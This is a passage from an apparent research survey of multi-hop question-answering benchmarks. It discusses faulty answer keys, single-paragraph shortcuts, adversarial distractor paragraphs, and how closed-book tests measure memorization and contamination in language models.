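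To measure human performance on HotpotQA, Yang and colleagues had at least three additional workers answer each of 1,000 questions. They compared the question writer's answer with whichever new answer matched it best, and the average F1 was 91.40. Because the question writer already knew the intended answer, the missing 8.6 points mostly reflect differences in wording and disagreements about what the answer is. They also calculated an upper bound of 98.77 by treating each worker's answer in turn as the prediction and keeping the best match, which means that at least two workers gave almost the same answer to nearly every question. Neither score is comparable with the 81.2% above, which comes from a judge and a single answer key.

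### Questions with wrong or incomplete keys

The Hield item's key is out of date, but it still follows from the paragraph, so it does little harm if the prompt tells the model to answer from the text. Other keys are flawed even when judged against the benchmark's own paragraphs. Tao and colleagues removed seven questions from a sample of 80 MuSiQue questions, and these seven show several ways a key can fail.

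Some answer keys list only one of several correct answers. One question asks "Who is the child of Mahmoud Mirza's father?" The key is Ahmad Shah Qajar, Mahmoud Mirza's brother, but all nine models that Tao and colleagues tested answered "Mahmoud Mirza", which is trivial but correct. Another question asks which team the BBC's African Footballer of the Year for 2017 plays for. The key is the Egyptian national team, and the models named the player's club. A third asks what Bancroft's county borders, and the key lists only one of several neighboring counties. Tao and colleagues also found a four-hop question, about the Somali Ajuran Empire and the border of Thailand, that they could not interpret as a single question.

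Four audits give some idea of how common such problems are.

| Audit | Sample | Problems found | Questions that people checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 2018 | 100 from HotpotQA | 2% unanswerable | All |
| Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* | 250 each from HotpotQA, SQuAD2.0 and DROP | Up to 30% wrong, ambiguous or too open-ended | Those that at least one model missed |
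| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 50 each from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, Quoref and DROP | 19.5% with a wrong key | All |
| Tao and colleagues, 2026 | 80 from MuSiQue | 8.75% defective | Those that at most two of nine models got right |

The percentages differ partly because the audits count different things. Yang and colleagues counted only unanswerable questions, whereas most of the problems Vendrow and colleagues found were questions too open-ended for anyone to list every acceptable answer. Ho and colleagues' 19.5% is an average over four datasets, so the rate for HotpotQA or 2WikiMultihopQA alone may be quite different.

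Checking only the questions that models miss saves a lot of work, but it overlooks any bad question on which the models' answers match the key. Vendrow and colleagues therefore describe their counts as lower bounds. For example, this kind of audit would miss an error in the key if a model had memorized the wrong answer.

Cleaning eliminated between 77% and 91% of the errors on the three reading-comprehension benchmarks. OpenAI's o1, at its high reasoning setting, missed only 5 of the 557 questions that remained. The drop in errors probably overstates how many were caused by flawed questions, because removing an ambiguous question also removes a real error if the model's answer wasn't supported by any reading of it.

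### Chains that the text does not support

An answer key can be correct even when the answer does not follow from the paragraphs. Bänziger, Laguna and colleagues (2026), in *CONRAG*, looked for such cases while building a test of whether search systems can explain how two entities are connected. They used the 2,066 MuSiQue validation questions that form a single chain and 6,785 two-hop questions from 2WikiMultihopQA.

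Their check counts an entity as present in a paragraph if all the words of its name occur there, ignoring capital letters and accents. The starting entity and the answer must each be present in a gold paragraph, and a bridge entity must be present in both paragraphs it connects. If any of these is missing, the chain has a link that the text does not support. By this standard, 312 of the MuSiQue questions (15.1%) and 95 of the 2WikiMultihopQA questions (1.4%) have at least one unsupported link.

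Some of these will be false alarms. A paragraph may support a link but still fail because it says "American" and never "United States". In 163 of the MuSiQue questions, the missing entity is the starting one. A language model chose the starting entity for some questions, and when Bänziger and colleagues checked 100 of its choices, 8 were wrong.

The check also misses real defects, because a paragraph can contain two names without describing the relation between them. The sentence about Rakel Dink and the Hrant Dink Foundation, for example, would pass. The low figure for 2WikiMultihopQA is therefore less reassuring than it looks, since the program that built the dataset had already checked for names in much the same way, and mismatches like this one remained.

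A model can answer a question correctly despite an unsupported link. The check flagged 15.1% of questions in MuSiQue, while the error rate in Tao and colleagues' runs was 12.6%. The two samples differ, but models seem to answer many of the flagged questions correctly. Either the text supports those answers in words that the check did not recognize, or the models fill the gap from memory or by guessing.

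### Why close scores cannot rank models

A benchmark's noise ceiling is the score a model would get if it answered every question correctly. Faulty answer keys lower this ceiling. If correct answers are marked wrong on 10% of the questions, the ceiling is 90%. A model can only score higher by giving wrong answers that match the key.

Near the ceiling, errors in the answer key can rank the worse of two models higher. Suppose the key is wrong for 10% of the questions. Model A correctly answers 98% of the other questions, and model B 94%. On the questions with a faulty key, A's answers match the key 20% of the time and B's 60%, perhaps because B saw the benchmark in training. A then scores 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 20 = 90.2, and B scores 0.9 × 94 + 0.1 × 60 = 90.6.

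The three models' scores on MuSiQue are within 2.6 points of each other, or about 21 questions out of 790. If the whole set has the same proportion of defective questions as the sample of 80, about 69 are defective, more than three times the difference between the best and worst model. Chance also gives a single score a margin of error of about 2.3 points either way with 790 questions, and more than 3 with 300. The models may well still differ in ability, since they are 15.0 points apart on Tao and colleagues' rewritten version of the same questions.

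The sample of 80 questions also gives a rough idea of how many of the models' remaining errors come from defective questions. Without the seven defective questions, the three models averaged 94.9%, which leaves about four errors each. If each model also missed all seven defective questions, those account for nearly two thirds of its errors. Part of the accuracy gain from excluding these questions comes from how they were selected, because Tao and colleagues looked for defects only among questions that most models had missed. The sample is also small, so the true share of defective questions could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 17%.

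The mean error on HotpotQA is 18.8%. If bad questions caused 77% of that error, the lowest share that Vendrow and colleagues found for reading comprehension, about 4 percentage points would remain. This estimate applies a result from early 2025 to newer models and a different judge, so it could easily be off by a factor of two. The remaining points would include failures to combine facts, which the benchmark is supposed to measure, but also overlooked sentences, answers from memory that contradict the text, and mistakes by the judge.

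## Answering from one paragraph, and harder distractors

In 2019, three research groups found that many HotpotQA questions have shortcuts that let a model answer from a single paragraph. Two of those groups, and others since, have tried to remove these shortcuts with distractors that are harder to rule out.

### The bonobo question

One HotpotQA question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala protects. Min and colleagues print all ten paragraphs that come with this question. One gold paragraph describes the Lomako Forest Reserve in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which protects bonobos, and the other gives the bonobo's former name, "pygmy chimpanzee".

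The eight distractors cover a reserve for rare plants in northern France, a French commune known for its fossils, a wildlife refuge in Louisiana, and five parks, reserves and islets in the French Caribbean. The TF-IDF search seems to have matched the words "Réserve Naturelle". One of the islets has goats, but only the bonobo paragraph is about an animal, and only that paragraph gives a former name, so a reader can answer the question without learning what lives at Lomako.

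This shortcut is entity-type matching. The reader uses the question to work out what kind of thing to look for, then picks the only candidate of that kind. This requires no memory of bonobos, but it depends on the other nine paragraphs, because a single distractor about another renamed animal would leave two candidates. The same question can therefore need one hop with one set of paragraphs and two hops with another.

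### A model that cannot combine paragraphs

Min and colleagues built a model that could use only such shortcuts. They started from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and gave it the question with one paragraph at a time. For each paragraph, the model scores four possibilities: the answer is a stretch of the text, the answer is "yes", the answer is "no", or the paragraph does not contain the answer. After all ten paragraphs are scored, a program takes the one with the lowest no-answer score and outputs the highest-scoring of its other three options.

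This model reached 67.08 F1 on the development set, less than three points below the 69.76 that the best system on HotpotQA's leaderboard in March 2019 scored on the hidden test set. The model reads each paragraph separately, so combining paragraphs can't account for any of its score. It also can't answer directly from memory, because it has to copy the answer from the paragraph or answer yes or no.

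The score doesn't mean that 67% of the questions have a shortcut, because F1 gives partial credit and the model can sometimes guess correctly between two or three candidates of the right type. Still, the model needed little of the question. F1 fell only to 52.13 when Min and colleagues cut each question to five words, starting from the question word, so that the bonobo question became "What is the former name".

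Adding more distractors of the same kind did not solve the problem. When Min and colleagues mixed the two gold paragraphs with 500 retrieved by TF-IDF, the model still scored 53.12.

Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested a model that scores each sentence against the question without seeing the others, then picks one. On HotpotQA, it picked a sentence containing the answer 57.2% of the time, compared with 5.4% for a random choice. On SQuAD, whose questions rarely need more than one hop, it did so 88.0% of the time.

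One of their examples asks in which city a hotel company has its head office, and identifies the company only through the Oberoi family. A sentence in the context reads "The Oberoi Group is a hotel company with its head office in Delhi." It shares so many words with the question that a model can find it without connecting the family to the company. Unlike entity-type matching, this shortcut can survive even if the distractors mention plenty of other cities. (The 57.2% is somewhat generous, because finding the right sentence is easier than picking the answer out of it.)

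Chen and Durrett also turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test, with the right answer and nine random entities from the paragraphs as options. A model that saw only the question and the options got 68.0% right. Two models that also had the paragraphs got 70.0% and 68.8%, so the paragraphs hardly helped. Random entities are often the wrong type of answer, and better options would presumably lower the 68.0%. Anyone who converts a multi-hop benchmark to multiple choice should still start by testing a model without the paragraphs.

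### What people can do with a gold paragraph missing

Min and colleagues gave 200 bridge questions to graduate students in natural language processing. One group had all ten paragraphs and scored 87.37 F1. Another group had nine, without the gold paragraph that identifies the bridge entity, and scored 82.06.

The five-point difference shows that a shortcut was available for most of the questions, but not that the first group used one, because people who don't need a paragraph may still read it and rely on it. Models that see the full context may likewise rely on paragraphs they could have answered without.

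To find out where the shortcuts come from, Min and colleagues sorted 100 bridge questions by hand.

| Category | Share | What an example asks for | Can better distractors help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | 27% | The city of the university where Ralph Hefferline was a psychology professor | Not needed, since other universities already appear |
| Weak distractors | 35% | The government position of the woman who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell* | Yes |
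| Redundant evidence | 26% | The founder of Kaiser Ventures, with a description of him as the father of modern American shipbuilding | No |
| Single-hop | 8% | The release date of an album by the band Poison | No |
| Wrong or ambiguous key | 4% | | No |

In the Corliss Archer item, only one actress in the ten paragraphs held a government position, so the question can be answered without knowing the film. In the Kaiser item, the company has only one founder, so the remark about shipbuilding is unnecessary.

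So 69% of these questions have a shortcut. Yang and colleagues had classified 100 questions from the development and test sets by hand and counted 92 as multi-hop. The results probably differ partly because of what was counted as multi-hop, since a question can describe two steps even when its paragraphs make one of them unnecessary. According to the table, even perfect distractors would make only 62% of bridge questions multi-hop, which is the 27% that already are plus the 35% with weak distractors.

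Comparison questions are harder to answer from one paragraph. Min and colleagues used rules to sort them into 45% that always need both paragraphs, such as "Who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively?", 36% that may need both depending on the facts, and 17% that need only one. The single-paragraph model scored 54.46, 56.16 and 70.54 F1 on these groups. The first two scores are close to chance, since most comparison questions have two possible answers.

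About 21% of the questions in the development set are comparison questions. If Min and colleagues' proportions hold for the whole set, 31% to 38% of its questions require two hops. This estimate is rough because it rests on a sample of 100 bridge questions, but the true share is very unlikely to be near 92%.

### Choosing distractors that mislead the model

The 35% with weak distractors seem easiest to repair. Min and colleagues retrieved 50 paragraphs for each question with the usual TF-IDF search, ran their single-paragraph model on all of them, and kept the eight with the lowest no-answer scores, which the model was most likely to mistake for the source of the answer. Fewer than 10% of these new distractors were among the original ones. In a second version, they first removed candidates whose entity type differed from that of the gold paragraphs.

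They then tested the model on the new distractors, retrained it on training questions with distractors chosen the same way, and tested it again.

| Distractors in the test | F1 after training on the original distractors | F1 after training on the adversarial ones |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.08 | 59.12 |
| Adversarial | 46.84 | 60.10 |
| Adversarial, matching entity type | 40.73 | 58.42 |

The new distractors lowered the model's score from 67.08 to 46.84, but after retraining it scored 60.10 on the same test. About two thirds of the original drop therefore came from a mismatch between the training data and the test, so the drop overstates how well the new distractors closed the shortcuts. The retrained model still reads one paragraph at a time, so it cannot have learned to combine facts across paragraphs and must have learned other cues that the new distractors left in place.

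Questions that harder distractors can't fix account for only part of the 60.10 F1. If the model solved every redundant-evidence and single-hop bridge question and kept its usual score on comparison questions, it would get about 39 F1. The other 21 points must come from lucky guesses, partial credit, and bridge questions whose shortcuts the new distractors should have removed.

Repeating the procedure against the retrained model might well lower its score again, but the distractors would still be limited to paragraphs that resemble the question. As the Kevin Larsen example showed, a good distractor for the second hop may share almost no words with the question. MuSiQue instead filters the questions, removing those that a model can answer with a hop missing.

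### Altered copies of the gold paragraph

Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, used a program to write new distractors instead of searching for existing ones. They had found shortcuts in 26 of 50 HotpotQA bridge questions. One of these questions asks what the father of the goalkeeper Kasper Schmeichel was voted by the IFFHS, a football statistics body, in 1992. Only one of the ten paragraphs mentions such a vote, so the question can be answered without identifying the father.

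Their procedure, AddDoc, makes a false copy of the paragraph that contains the answer. Another of their questions asks where the singer Sachin Warrier's former employer has its headquarters. Warrier worked for Tata Consultancy Services, which is in Mumbai. In the copy of the Tata paragraph, the program replaces "Mumbai" with a related word, "Delhi". That change alone would contradict the original by giving Warrier's employer two locations, so the program also replaces the company's name with a random article title. The finished copy describes an Indian information technology company called Valencia Street Circuit Limited, headquartered in Delhi.

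A model that looks for any company headquarters now finds two, but it can ignore the second if it has identified Warrier's employer. Jiang and Bansal also add the real paragraph about the Valencia Street Circuit, so that models can't learn to ignore paragraphs whose titles appear nowhere else. Each added paragraph replaces an old distractor. They checked 50 altered items and found no false answer that contradicted the real one.

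In the main test, the program inserted four false copies for each gold paragraph that contained the answer. The table gives EM.

| Model | Original test | AddDoc test | AddDoc test after training on AddDoc items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42.32 | 26.67 | 37.65 |
| Baseline that also learns to mark supporting sentences | 43.12 | 34.00 | 44.65 |
| Two-hop model | 47.68 | 34.71 | 40.72 |
| Two-hop model that also learns to mark supporting sentences | 46.41 | 32.30 | 46.87 |

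The baseline closely follows Yang and colleagues' system, which reads all ten paragraphs together, so its recovery after retraining is harder to interpret than the single-paragraph model's. It may have learned to use the first hop, or only to recognize false copies. The models that also learned to mark supporting sentences recovered completely. This fits the first explanation, since the supporting sentences include the one that identifies the bridge entity, but it doesn't rule out the second.

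The errors are better evidence of shortcuts than the drop in EM. Among questions that the baseline had previously answered correctly but now got wrong, 96.3% of its new answers included text from a false copy, as one would expect from a model that searches for a headquarters without identifying the employer. However, some of these answers ran across several paragraphs, so not all of them clearly chose the false answer.

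Some questions could still be answered from one paragraph after harder distractors were added. One example is "Who produced the film that was Jennifer Kent's directorial debut?" A single paragraph states both that *The Babadook* was Kent's debut and who produced it, so no distractor can make the question require another hop without contradicting that paragraph.

Jiang and Bansal advise question writers to keep the last step vague. Their example of a good question is the one about Corliss Archer. Its last step asks only for a government position, so it offers few words to match. Min and colleagues used the same question to illustrate weak distractors. Both are right, because vague wording makes it harder to find the answer by matching words, but a model can still find it by entity type unless the distractors include other people with government positions.

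### Complete competing chains

AddDoc's false paragraphs match the second hop and connect to nothing else. In *Reasoning Chain Based Adversarial Attack for Multi-hop Question Answering*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2021) modeled each question as a chain of entities and aimed a distracting sentence at a chosen hop. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) built complete competing chains. They also studied newer models, which answer from a prompt without training on the benchmark.

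Bhuiya and colleagues first tested AddDoc on 2,000 questions and found no harmful effect. Llama-2-13B rose from 50.3 F1 to 51.7, Llama-2-70B rose from 53.9 to 54.6, and Mixtral stayed at 58.0. They conclude that these models do not depend on simple word matching as earlier models did. The false paragraphs may also have been easy to dismiss because of conspicuous mismatches, such as an information technology company with the name of a Spanish racetrack.

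The models still had some shortcuts. When Bhuiya and colleagues removed the gold paragraph for the first hop, Llama-2-13B scored 44.2 F1, compared with 68.7 on a similar set of complete items. In a separate test of 1,000 questions, it got at least one of the two sub-questions wrong for about a fifth of the questions it answered correctly. For older models trained on the benchmark, that share had been close to half.

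To build a competing chain, Bhuiya and colleagues start from a question that people have split into two sub-questions. A program replaces a detail in one of them with something similar. GPT-4 then writes two paragraphs that answer the altered sub-questions.

One question asks for the seating capacity of the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games. The gold paragraphs lead to the Androscoggin Bank Colisée, which holds 4,000 people, or 3,677 seated. To create the distractors, the program changes "home" to "playoff". In one fake paragraph, the team plays its playoff games at the Maple Leaf Arena, and in the other, that arena has 4,500 seats. The fake paragraphs form a complete chain, but its answer is wrong because the question asks about home games.

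A playoff game can also be a home game, so a reader might object to that example. The detail is clearer in another item, about the 2003 remake of a 1983 video game by Bally Midway. The fake chain starts from a 1983 game by Atari, and GPT-4 followed it and named the wrong creator. To check for flawed items, Bhuiya and colleagues read 100 of the 547 that altered a name and found no contradictions. They also read all 132 others and discarded 13. In a user study, people had no difficulty finding the right answers.

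The fake paragraphs replaced existing distractors, so every item still had ten paragraphs. The language models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Longformer is an older model that Bhuiya and colleagues trained on HotpotQA for comparison.

| Model | F1, original | F1, with fake paragraphs | Drop when fakes form a chain | Drop when they don't | Drop when all match the second hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
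| Llama-2-13B | 45.8 | 33.8 | 15.2 | 7.0 | 7.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 68.1 | 48.4 | 21.1 | 17.0 | 15.6 |
| Llama-2-70B | 67.7 | 53.2 | 15.6 | 12.8 | 10.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.2 | 52.7 | 23.8 | 25.2 | 16.1 |
| Longformer | 82.1 | 62.2 | 17.6 | 23.3 | 23.7 |

Scores fell further when there were more fake paragraphs. GPT-3.5 lost 20.6 points with two and 35.4 with four. GPT-4 lost 14 points with four, even though GPT-4 had written the fake paragraphs itself.

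Bhuiya and colleagues emphasize that complete chains of fake paragraphs hurt most of the language models (three of four) more than unconnected fake paragraphs did. For Mixtral and Llama-2-70B, however, the difference is only a few points, and most of the drop in their performance occurs even when the fake paragraphs do not form a chain.

### Whether a lower score reveals a shortcut

All these studies report that models do worse with harder distractors. This shows directly that the test has become harder, but it does not by itself establish that the earlier scores came from shortcuts. Tao and colleagues similarly note that a drop in accuracy does not establish that the remaining correct answers depend on every intended hop.

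A model could answer "4,500" to the question about the Maineiacs by taking a shortcut and looking for any arena with a seating capacity. It could also reach the same answer by combining two facts, going from the team to the Maple Leaf Arena and from there to the number of seats, but overlooking the word "home".

The same ambiguity affects overall scores. Suppose a model performs both hops on every question and answers 90 of 100 correctly. If competing chains lead it to the wrong bridge entity on 18 of those 90, its score falls to 72. A second model also starts at 90, but 36 of its correct answers come from shortcuts. If the new distractors leave two candidate answers for each of those 36 and the model guesses between them, its score also falls to about 72. Both scores drop by about 18 points, although the first model never took a shortcut.

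Other explanations are possible. The model may have failed to find the evidence among more similar paragraphs, or a badly written distractor may have given the question a second right answer. A model trained on the benchmark may have struggled because the distractors were unfamiliar, which was largely the problem for Min and colleagues' model.

Distractors that match only the second hop are better evidence of shortcuts, because a model that has correctly performed the first hop should rarely choose them. This makes Jiang and Bansal's 96.3% more informative than their drop in EM. For the same reason, the last column of the preceding table is better evidence that GPT-3.5 used shortcuts than its larger loss to complete chains. Complete chains are still useful for testing whether a model checks every detail of the question.

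Bhuiya and colleagues point out that a model that withstands an attack is not necessarily robust, because it may have a weakness that the attack does not address. AddDoc had no effect on Llama-2-13B, for example, but their own distractor paragraphs lowered its score by 12 points.

### What newer models do

The scores of BERT and the other models from 2019 are out of date, but the classification by Min and colleagues is still relevant because researchers still use the same questions and paragraphs. Min and colleagues' single-paragraph test would be harder to interpret with a current model, though, because the model could fill in the missing hop from memory.

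Yun and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025 on *CRiT-QA*, which adds N competing chains to each N-hop question, each leaving the correct chain at a different hop. Every wrong entity has the same type as the one it competes with, so models can't find the answer by matching entity types. Adding these chains to the gold paragraphs reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's EM by 3.1 points, from 50.86 to 47.74. (The paper's main results give 44.27 for what should be the same test, which would make the drop 6.6.) The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B lost 5.5 points. These losses are modest, perhaps because the competing chains use different relations from those in the question, so a careful reader can rule them out.

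In the most recent test, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max 300 of Bhuiya and colleagues' items, each with two connected fake paragraphs. The models got between 86.7% and 88.3% right. Even if the fake paragraphs caused every error, they lowered accuracy by only about 12 points on average. GPT-3.5's F1 score fell by roughly twice that, although the two measures are not strictly comparable.

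Tao and colleagues also tested the same three models on FalseCoTQA. Serbanescu and colleagues introduced it in 2025, adding complete false lines of reasoning, which they call "knowledge-grounded", to existing multi-hop questions. These appear alongside ordinary distractors. On a sample of 300 questions from the version based on MuSiQue, the models scored 63.0%, 64.3% and 64.0%, compared with an average of 87.4% on ordinary MuSiQue questions.

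It is unclear how much of the 24-point difference comes from the false chains, because the two samples contain different questions. Some false chains may also support their answers well enough to make the question ambiguous. A fair comparison would test the same models on the same questions with and without the false chains, after people had checked that each question still had only one right answer.

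In Tao and colleagues' own paired comparison, competing chains lowered the scores of six earlier models by 39 points on average and those of the three current models by 10. Current models are much better at rejecting wrong chains, but on both FalseCoTQA and Bhuiya and colleagues' items, when a gold paragraph was deleted from a question they had answered correctly, they still answered correctly more than half the time. This may be because both sets start from questions about the real world. A model that has memorized who remade Bally Midway's game can name him whatever is in the other paragraphs about Atari's.

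## Answering from memory when the paragraphs are in view

The usual check for memory is the closed-book control, in which researchers ask the question without any paragraphs.

### What models answer without any paragraphs

In *LASTINGBENCH*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran the control on nine models. They used the versions of the three benchmarks in LongBench, a collection of long-document tests. In *Hi-Q*, a paper on a search system for multi-hop questions, Kim, Park and Han (2026) ran it on 1,000 validation questions per benchmark. The table gives EM in percent. The last two rows are from *Hi-Q*, which has a GPT-5 score only for MuSiQue.

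| Model | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41 | 35 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39 | 33 | 17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 37 | 30 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 37 | 23 | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 28 | 27 | 7 |
| Phi-4 | 27 | 35 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 27 | 28 | 10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 26 | 28 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 24 | 9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 29.4 | 23.1 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5 | – | – | 25.0 |

GPT-5 answered nearly twice as many MuSiQue questions as GPT-4o-mini. It scored slightly below GPT-4o, but those two scores come from different questions and prompts, so they are weak evidence of which model remembers more. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and the best models of December 2026 may well do better.

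Some of these scores come largely from guessing. Comparison and bridge-comparison questions make up about half of 2WikiMultihopQA, and they usually have two possible answers. A model that guessed on all of them and missed every other question would score about 25%, which is higher than the scores of GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Guessing may also explain why Phi-4, a fairly small model, ties with GPT-4o on this dataset. In HotpotQA, where about a fifth of the questions are comparisons, guessing would add roughly 10 points. MuSiQue has no such questions, so its scores are the lowest but also the clearest evidence of memory.

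Fang and colleagues suggest that models do worse on MuSiQue because it is newer and its questions are more tightly connected to their paragraphs. Newness is a weak explanation, since 2WikiMultihopQA came out only a year earlier and both datasets are years older than the models. MuSiQue's lack of two-choice questions probably matters more, along with its longer reasoning chains and the filter that removed some questions a model could answer without reading the paragraphs.

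The prompt also affects closed-book results. In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026), accuracy on MuSiQue fell to nearly zero without documents, and the paper concludes that the models rely on the documents instead of memory. But most models answered "Unanswerable", and a model that abstains may still know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B, the one exception, is better evidence because it scored close to zero without abstaining, though it is a small model. A closed-book prompt meant to measure memory should ask for a best guess and rule out abstaining.

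### Knowing the facts or having seen the question

A model that answers the Diamond Head question closed-book may have learned about Buddy Hield from basketball news. It may also have seen the question and its answer, because HotpotQA has been public since 2018. Researchers call this second possibility benchmark contamination.

Either way, Premise 1 fails, because the model can answer from memory. If the model knows a lot about basketball, a high score probably means it will do well on other basketball questions too, but memorized benchmark answers won't help it outside the benchmark.

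The closed-book score does not distinguish between the two, so Fang and colleagues added two tests in which the model sees the full context but the question has changed. In one, GPT-4o rewords the question without changing its meaning. A model that depends on having seen the original wording should do worse. Qwen3-8B fell from 83% to 50% on 2WikiMultihopQA, which fits memorization. However, Phi-4 rose from 63% to 80% on the same benchmark, which memorization can't explain. The rewording may have made some questions clearer and others harder, or the samples may be too small for the differences to be reliable.

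In the other test, GPT-4o rewrites the question so that it contradicts the original, and the model being tested may reply that it doesn't know. Fang and colleagues count how often the model still gives the original answer. On HotpotQA, Claude 3 Haiku did so 40% of the time and Qwen2.5-32B 37%, compared with 18% for GPT-4o and 13% for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had the highest closed-book scores on HotpotQA, so they should have given the original answer most often if the test measured memory.

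Shortcuts seem a more likely explanation than memory. If the contradictory version of the Diamond Head question is about a player who was not the MVP, a model that just looks for a professional player in the unchanged context may still answer "Sacramento Kings", even if it learned nothing about Hield in training.

Using DeepSeek-R1 as the detector, Fang and colleagues flagged 81% of 2WikiMultihopQA questions, 71% of HotpotQA questions and 61% of MuSiQue questions as leaked. These figures are much too high to treat as contamination rates. A question counts as leaked if the model answers it closed-book, gives the original answer to the contradictory version, or gets the reworded version wrong. In their printed algorithm, the last condition applies even if the model also got the original question wrong, so a question that is merely difficult counts as leaked.

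They then rewrote the evidence for the flagged questions to support a different answer, in one example changing "Dubai" to "Mars". DeepSeek-V3's score fell 30% on HotpotQA, the largest decline on that benchmark. This test does not isolate contamination either, because the new text conflicts with ordinary world knowledge as much as it does with memorized answers. Scores fell less when a model picked the replacement answers at random, so the strangeness of the replacements may explain some of the larger decline.

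New questions are a better way to tell the two apart, because no model can have memorized them. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) introduces two sets of 300 questions with longer chains, mostly of three to five hops. A language model wrote the first set from HotpotQA's Wikipedia pages and the second from 2WikiMultihopQA's database facts. Without passages, the question-answering model correctly answered 14.3% of the first set and 14.7% of the second. In the second set, 73 questions compare three or four people or things, so guessing among them could account for about half of that set's correct answers. The first set starts from the pages of existing HotpotQA questions, so a model that had memorized those questions would have had an advantage. Still, these results suggest that general knowledge is enough to answer some questions with fairly long chains.

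Another rough check would be to collect questions with wrong answer keys and see how often a model's closed-book answers match those keys. Frequent matches would suggest that the model has memorized the benchmark, because a model that has learned only the facts should rarely give the same wrong answers.

### Subtracting the closed-book score

It is tempting to correct for memory by subtracting the closed-book score from the score with the full context. Let *a* be the share of questions that a model answers correctly both with and without the paragraphs, *b* the share it answers correctly only with them, and *c* the share it answers correctly only without them. Then:

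full score − closed-book score = (a + b) − (a + c) = b − c ≤ b

The difference is therefore a lower bound on *b*, the share of questions that the model answers correctly only with the context. *b* can be larger than the difference because the context can also cause errors, for instance when a distractor misleads a model that would have remembered the answer. In Fang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o scored 69% on HotpotQA with the context and 41% without it, so the context helped with at least 28% of the questions.

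The paragraphs may have helped without the model composing facts. A model that can't recall the bonobo's former name may still find it in the paragraphs by matching the entity type, and that question would count toward the 28%.

The difference also doesn't give an upper bound on how often GPT-4o composed facts from the context, because it may have combined the paragraphs on many of the questions it could also answer from memory. The two scores are consistent with composition on anywhere from none of the questions to all 69% that it got right.

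### When the model remembers one fact out of two

More seriously, closed-book tests can miss cases where a model remembers only one of the two facts needed to answer a two-hop question. Without the paragraphs, the model usually has to remember both facts, but with the paragraphs in view, it can read the one it doesn't remember.

Suppose a model knows each of the two facts with probability 0.5, independently. It knows both with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so without lucky guesses it can answer at most 25% of the questions closed-book. It also knows neither with probability 0.25, so it can supply at least one hop from memory in the other 75%. Someone who saw only the closed-book score might conclude that 75% of the questions test in-context composition, when only 25% are sure to require both facts from the text.

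Adding hops lowers the closed-book score, which makes recall look like less of a problem, but it also raises the chance that a model can recall at least one of the facts instead of reading it. If a model knows each fact independently with probability p, it knows all k of them with probability pᵏ and at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Hops (p = 0.5) | Knows every fact | Knows at least one |
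|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 93.75% |

*Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* concludes that its benchmarks require retrieval because closed-book scores on its longer questions are low. Most of the questions probably require some retrieval. But if we ignore guessing, a score of 14.3% on an equal mix of three-, four- and five-hop questions is what we would expect from a model that knows about 60% of the individual facts. That model could supply at least one hop from memory in about 97% of the questions.

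In practice the facts are not independent. Frey (2026) found in *FondueQA* that models fill gaps in the evidence more successfully when the missing facts involve popular entities. A model that knows one fact about a celebrity is likely to know another, so remembered facts tend to cluster in the same questions. At one extreme, a model with a closed-book score of 25% knows both facts in a quarter of the questions and neither in the rest. At the other, it knows at least one fact in every question. With that score, the share of questions in which the model knows at least one fact could be anywhere from 25% to 100%.

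Frey built FondueQA to study partial recall directly. Each fact needed for an answer appears in exactly one document, so removing that document removes a known hop, which the model must fill in from memory or fail. The questions are also new, so contamination is a less likely explanation for success.

On these questions, the paragraph that identifies the bridge entity can be more useful than the one that contains the answer. If the model were matching entity types, we would expect the opposite, since that shortcut needs only the answer's paragraph. The result makes sense if the model is answering from memory. With the tournament paragraph, it reads that Hield was the MVP and has to recall only which team he plays for. With the Hield paragraph instead, it must recall who won an award at a minor college tournament, which is probably harder.

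Frey also found that models may recall a missing fact when asked for it in isolation but fail to use it when given only part of the evidence. Plausible rival entities in the context made this worse, lowering EM by up to 15 points. For example, a model might recall that Hield won the award in 2015 when asked directly, but still answer with another player because that player's paragraph is in the context.

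Models can also make the reverse mistake. In *LLMs Struggle to Perform Counterfactual Reasoning with Parametric Knowledge*, models had trouble combining facts from the prompt with facts from memory, and often relied on memory alone. So a model could use memory for a hop in 75% of the questions in the worked example, but may do so in considerably fewer.

There is some evidence that stronger models often answer from memory. When Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 write search queries for the later steps of a question, it frequently named bridge entities that the search had never retrieved. They kept the weaker GPT-4o-mini for their main experiments because accuracy is a poorer measure of a search system when the model already knows more of the answers. The three 2026 models that Tao and colleagues tested still answered 65.4% of MuSiQue questions correctly, on average, without the evidence for one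 hop. That is far above any closed-book score in the table, although shortcuts must account for some of it.

### Dropping the questions a model can answer closed-book

A common remedy is to run the closed-book control first and discard every question the model gets right. In the worked example, this would remove the 25 questions out of 100 for which the model knows both facts. The model still knows one fact in 50 of the remaining 75, so the share of questions with at least one known fact falls only from 75% to 67%.

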